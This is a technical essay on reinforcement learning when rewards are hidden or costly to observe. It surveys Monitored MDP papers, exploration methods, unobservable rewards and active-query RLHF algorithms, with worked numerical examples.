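*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no feedback, but the spill is just as bad.

Their model has two parts, an environment and a monitor. The environment is an ordinary decision process. The monitor is a second process with its own states, actions and rewards, and it determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward or a blank. What the agent does in the environment can change the monitor's state, for example when the robot walks into a room with a working sensor. The agent always sees both states and the monitor's reward. It tries to maximise the discounted sum of both rewards, including the environment rewards it doesn't see.

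Active RL is the special case in which the monitor has one state and two actions: "ask", which gives a reward of −c, and "don't ask", which gives a reward of 0. In the general case, the agent may have no direct way to ask, a request may fail, and the penalty for asking may vary.

An agent in this setting has to decide how to treat rewards it does not see. Suppose a round trip between states A and B gives a reward of −10 in one direction and 2 in the other, while a round trip between B and C gives a total of zero. An agent that treats unseen rewards as zero can ask to see the 2 and not the −10. The trip to A then appears to earn 2 and looks better than the trip to C, although it loses 8.

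Parisi and colleagues tested several ways of handling blanks on three small grids. A Q-learner that treated them as zeros walked straight across penalty squares without asking to see the reward. Another ignored every step with a blank, so it learned only from steps on which it had asked, and it never stopped asking. A third filled each blank with the average reward it had seen for the same state-action pair, and it found the optimal policy on all three grids. This method provably converges to an optimal policy if the agent can reach every combination of states from every other, can see each reward under some conditions, and never sees a false reward.

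### A button and two coins

Convergence also requires the agent to keep exploring, and standard exploration can fail here. In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) illustrate the problem with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts next to the small coin. It can see a coin's value only if it has first pressed a button, and pressing the button reduces its total reward. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pressing the button, but the agent has to press it at some point to learn this.

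Suppose the small coin is worth 0.1 and lies one step away, the large coin is worth 1 and lies five steps away, and γ = 0.9. The button is at the starting point and costs 0.5. An optimistic agent starts by assuming that both coins are worth 1, so it estimates the value of going left at 0.9 and of going right at 0.59. Pressing the button would only lower either value. The agent therefore goes left, receives 0.09 after discounting, and sees a blank instead of the reward. Since the blank gives it no reason to change its estimate, it goes left in every episode.

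The optimist earns 9 over 100 episodes. If it had pressed the button once before taking the small coin, it would have discovered the mistake and earned about 58. More frequent rewards wouldn't necessarily help. If every empty square carried a visible penalty that grew with the distance from the large coin, the optimist would still go left, because that ends the penalties sooner.

Krueger and colleagues' rule for bandits is that an agent should try a worse arm only if it will query the reward. This rule doesn't apply to the button, which the agent should press even though the press earns nothing and reveals no coin. The rule assumes that a pull has no effect on later rounds, whereas a press determines what the agent can see several steps later. A weaker version for whole plans is that an agent should give up reward on a detour to learn about rewards only if the detour ends with a reward it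 can see.

Unavoidable rewards still cancel when the agent compares policies, but the agent may have to pay to see them anyway if it can't pay for each reward separately. Suppose the button is at the start of a Late Fork with five forced steps, and the monitor then costs 0.2 per step until the episode ends. Seeing one reward at the fork costs 6 × 0.2 = 1.2, compared with 0.2 if the agent could pay only at the fork.

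### Exploration that doesn't depend on rewards

Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling propose a method that separates exploring from earning reward. At each step t, the agent picks the state-action pair it has tried least often as its goal and divides log t by the number of times it has tried that pair. If the result exceeds a threshold, the agent heads for the goal. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated return.

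To navigate to each goal, the agent learns a separate set of values from a made-up reward of 1 for reaching that goal and 0 otherwise. The agent can always see this reward, so blanks can't mislead its exploration. Jin and colleagues used a similar made-up reward to explore without the environment's rewards. Because log t grows slowly, exploration takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time, and its behaviour converges to the optimal policy under the same conditions as before.

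The experiments used several kinds of monitor, including a button, a group of experts of whom only one is available at a time, and a sequence of penalized actions that the agent must get right before it sees any rewards. Of the six exploration methods tested, only the proposed one found the optimal policy in the vast majority of the 100 runs in every setting. Randomly hiding coin and penalty rewards half of the time was enough to make the optimistic agent settle for a poor policy.

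These scores come from testing the learned policy without exploration, so they leave out what the agent paid while learning. That amount could be large because the method tries all state-actions as evenly as it can, so in active RL it would keep querying forced steps whose rewards don't matter. In the experiments, the agent was still exploring after it had found the optimal policy.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that uses what it has learned about the monitor to plan which rewards to see. The agent keeps separate estimates of the environment's rewards, the monitor's rewards and the transitions. It alternates between episodes in which it tries to see rewards it has never seen and episodes in which it tries to earn as much reward as possible.

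This method did better than the 2024 one on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the other five, though Kazemipour and colleagues tuned its settings by hand for each environment. In one maze, an agent given a correct model of the monitor from the start needed 30% fewer steps on average to find the best policy. Seeing the next state for free is therefore more useful here than in active RL, because the agent can also use it to learn where and when rewards become visible.

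They also proved the first limit on how long learning takes in this setting. The number of steps on which the agent's policy falls short of its target by more than ε is at most on the order of

SAH / (ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ),

ignoring logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of combined states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. If a monitor works only 5% of the time, the bound is 20 times as high as for one that always works. The price of information rises by the same factor. At 0.2 per attempt, each reward that the agent actually sees costs 4 on average.

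### Rewards that nobody can ever see

If some rewards stay invisible whatever the agent does, the agent can't distinguish the true problem from others that differ only in those rewards. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* calls a problem solvable if one policy is optimal in all the versions that the agent can't tell apart. For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour and colleagues define the best policy as the one that does best in the worst case, which means assuming that every permanently invisible reward has the lowest possible value.

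In one example, an agent can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something it will never see, which is either a snake or a treasure chest. Suppose the gold is worth 0.1, the chest 1 and the snake −10, and the agent's prior gives a 99% chance that the chest is on the left. Going left is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89 on average, so an agent that planned with this prior would go left. An agent following the worst-case rule would still take the gold.

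By the definition above, a problem can be solvable even if the agent can never see some of its rewards. A Late Fork, for example, remains solvable when nobody can ever see the rewards of its forced steps, because those rewards don't affect which policy is best. Kazemipour and colleagues' claim that a single reward the agent can never see makes a problem unsolvable is therefore too strong.

An agent also needs time to learn that a reward is invisible and not just rarely visible. If a monitor shows visible rewards 5% of the time, the agent needs 59 blanks in a row to be 95% confident that a reward is invisible. In one of Kazemipour and colleagues' mazes, the invisible rewards are all −10, so the agent would lose 590 over 59 visits. Kazemipour and colleagues test only the learned policy, so their results don't include these losses either.

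An agent can sometimes infer an invisible reward from similar ones it has seen. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* tests this with a simulated robot that waters plants in a room of 10 × 10 squares. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one. There are more than 10²¹ possible states, far too many to list in a table, so the robot uses a neural network to predict rewards.

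When the robot could see rewards only in the left half of the room, it still watered plants correctly in both halves. Its average squared error in predicting rewards was almost the same in each half (a ratio of 1.004). The problem is formally unsolvable, since nothing the robot sees rules out the possibility that plants on the right should stay dry. The robot succeeded because plants in both halves have the same needs.

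The experiment was then repeated with four cacti in the right half, where watering a cactus costs 1.

The robot never saw this penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants. The ratio of errors rose above two billion, mostly because the errors on the left were so small. If predictions stay between −1 and 1, no squared error can exceed 4, so the average squared error on the left must have been below two billionths.

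A more cautious version trains 500 reward models, draws ten of them, and chooses a policy by its results under the worst of the ten. The cautious robot gave one unfamiliar kind of plant 81% less water than the ordinary robot, which watered it about four times per episode, and gave familiar plants slightly more. These results show that the robot was more cautious, but not whether the unfamiliar plants needed water.

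Watering on the right without seeing the rewards teaches the robot nothing about them, so it still has no reason to experiment there to learn about rewards. But the assumption that it can pay to see any reward that matters no longer holds. It has to rely on similarities between rewards, which can mislead it when a similarity is false, as with the cacti.

### Questions about past and imagined actions

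Krueger and colleagues allow queries only about the current state and action. If an agent can also ask about an imagined action, it can pull A, the arm with the higher expected reward, and ask about B. This gives it the same information for the same query cost as pulling B, without giving up any immediate reward. The rule about worse arms is still true, but it has no practical effect because the agent no longer needs to pull the worse arm.

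Asking about B without pulling it makes little difference in the earlier two-arm example, where a pull of B earns 0.12 less on average than a pull of A and the answer is worth 0.09 per later round. At c = 0.5, a question about B is worthwhile with 6 rounds left afterwards, and a queried pull with 7. The saving is larger when trying an arm is dangerous. If a pull of B had an expected loss of 50, the answer would have to add 50.5 to later rewards to justify a queried pull, but only 0.5 to justify a question.

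This argument depends on people judging an imagined action as accurately as a real one. If doctors overrate an untried treatment by 0.2, asking them more often won't correct the error. To compare treatments whose success rates differ by less than 0.2, the hospital still has to try them on patients and evaluate the results.

Questions about past actions are more limited, since the agent must have taken the action, but it no longer has to decide at the time whether the reward will matter. For example, a hospital whose evaluators are away for the weekend can give B to some patients on Saturday and pay for the evaluations on Monday. Pulling a worse arm blind can therefore make sense if the agent may query the reward later. The original rule assumed that the agent learned nothing from a blind pull, but now the pull leaves a record that the agent can pay to read.

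Learning the transitions first also becomes more attractive if the agent can ask about past visits. In the building with five rooms and two ends, an agent that explored before querying had to go back to both ends to see their rewards. Now it can explore for two episodes and then pay a total of 4 to learn what it received at the two ends. It visits the worse end only once, as often as an agent that queries everything at a cost of 14. Exploring first is now better by 10 however much the ends' rewards differ, whereas before it was better only if they differed by less than 10.

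An agent that can ask about rewards in places it has never visited still benefits from knowing the transitions, because it can avoid asking about outcomes that can't occur. Rewards that the agent will receive no matter what it does are still irrelevant.

### When states cost money and rewards are free

Parisi and colleagues note that researchers also use the name "active reinforcement learning" for problems in which the agent pays to see the state. If rewards are free in such a problem, the advice to learn the transitions first reverses, and the agent should learn the rewards first.

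Suppose the agent in the five rooms sees every reward but must pay 2 to see where a door has led. Mapping all ten doors would cost 20. The agent can instead learn what two plans earn without paying, by taking the left door every time in one episode and the right door every time in the next. It should consider buying part of the map only if some other combination of doors might earn more. If every room has a different reward, the agent gets the map for free, because each reward shows which room the agent is in.

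State information also differs from reward information in how long it remains useful. Suppose 30% of patients on B develop a complication that only a scan can reveal in time. The loss is 1 for sending such a patient home early, 0.2 for keeping a healthy patient in hospital, and 0 for the right choice. Without scans, the best policy is to keep everyone in hospital, which gives an average loss of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 per patient. A scan avoids this loss, so it is worth 0.14.

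If a scan costs 0.1, the doctors should scan every patient, including the thousandth. Each scan gives information about only one patient, and doctors who know how common the complication is still don't know who has it. By contrast, an agent that learns a fixed mean reward can use it in every later round. Even an agent that knew all the rewards and transitions would keep paying for scans.

When rewards are free and the agent pays to see its state instead, a bandit problem is an ordinary one, because there is only one state and so nothing to pay for. The agent learns something from every pull, so Krueger and colleagues' rule has no blind pulls to exclude. Rewards that the agent gets whatever it does still cancel when it compares actions, but ignoring them saves nothing because they are free to see. The agent can save instead by skipping observations of its state that couldn't change its next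 action. In Late Fork, where each action has a fixed result, an agent that knows the number of forced steps can count them and never needs to pay to see where it is.

### Comparing answers from a language model

Developers of language models often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, assume, as Zhan and colleagues do for episodes, that people's choices depend only on the difference between the two rewards. If the reward for answer y to prompt x is g(x) + h(x, y), where g(x) depends only on the prompt, then g(x) cancels in the difference and doesn't affect which answer people choose.

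The prompt term is like the reward for an unavoidable state-action, since the user chooses the prompt and the model has to answer it. Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes this term. With individual scores, people would have to score both answers before the term cancelled, as with the two equally unpleasant injections.

When the model gives a single answer, the agent also has little reason to explore the transitions first. The next state is the existing text plus whatever the model adds, so the agent knows the transition function from the start. In a longer conversation, the model's answer influences what the user writes next, which the developers can't fully predict. The term for the user's next prompt then depends on the model's policy, so it no longer cancels when people compare whole conversations.

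In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) designed an algorithm that chooses which pairs of answers a person should compare. For each prompt, it draws one answer at random and picks a second that might be much better. If it can already predict the difference in reward accurately enough, it uses the pair without asking anyone. Otherwise, it draws the second answer from its current policy instead, asks a person to compare the two, and updates its estimates.

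If rewards depend on d features and every suboptimal answer is worse than the best by at least Δ, the regret is on the order of d²/Δ and the number of queries is on the order of d²/Δ². Apart from logarithmic factors, neither depends on the number of possible answers. Ji and colleagues count regret and queries separately. At a price of c per query, their total would be on the order of d²/Δ + c·d²/Δ², with queries the larger part when c exceeds Δ. The assumption about Δ is hard to meet in language tasks, because a small change of wording can make an answer very slightly worse.

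The regret counts only the answer the algorithm picks, not the random one, on the assumption that users will choose the better of the two. An agent can therefore try a bad answer without adding to its regret. This weakens the first feature, which depends on the agent giving up reward whenever it tries a worse option.

Ji and colleagues also built a practical version, ADPO, which collects a human comparison only when the language model's prediction of which answer people would prefer is uncertain. Otherwise it trains on the prediction itself. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. The main result was that ADPO needed only about half as many human labels as the standard method. Its average score on a set of benchmarks was only slightly higher, by 0.35%.

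Cercola and colleagues estimate uncertainty with less computation by calculating it only for the last layer of the reward model, which has about 512 parameters. Their method picks a promising answer, then chooses a rival using a score that favours strong rivals and uncertain comparisons. In a test on minimising a standard mathematical function, the method needed the fewest comparisons when the score weighted these two aims equally. The method also made language-model training more efficient, but the model had only 70 million parameters, about 1% of the size of Ji and colleagues' model.

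Neither method weighs the cost of another comparison against how much it would increase the return. Wei and colleagues' 2026 algorithm for choosing between language models comes closer to active RL because developers can set its budget based on the cost of an evaluation.
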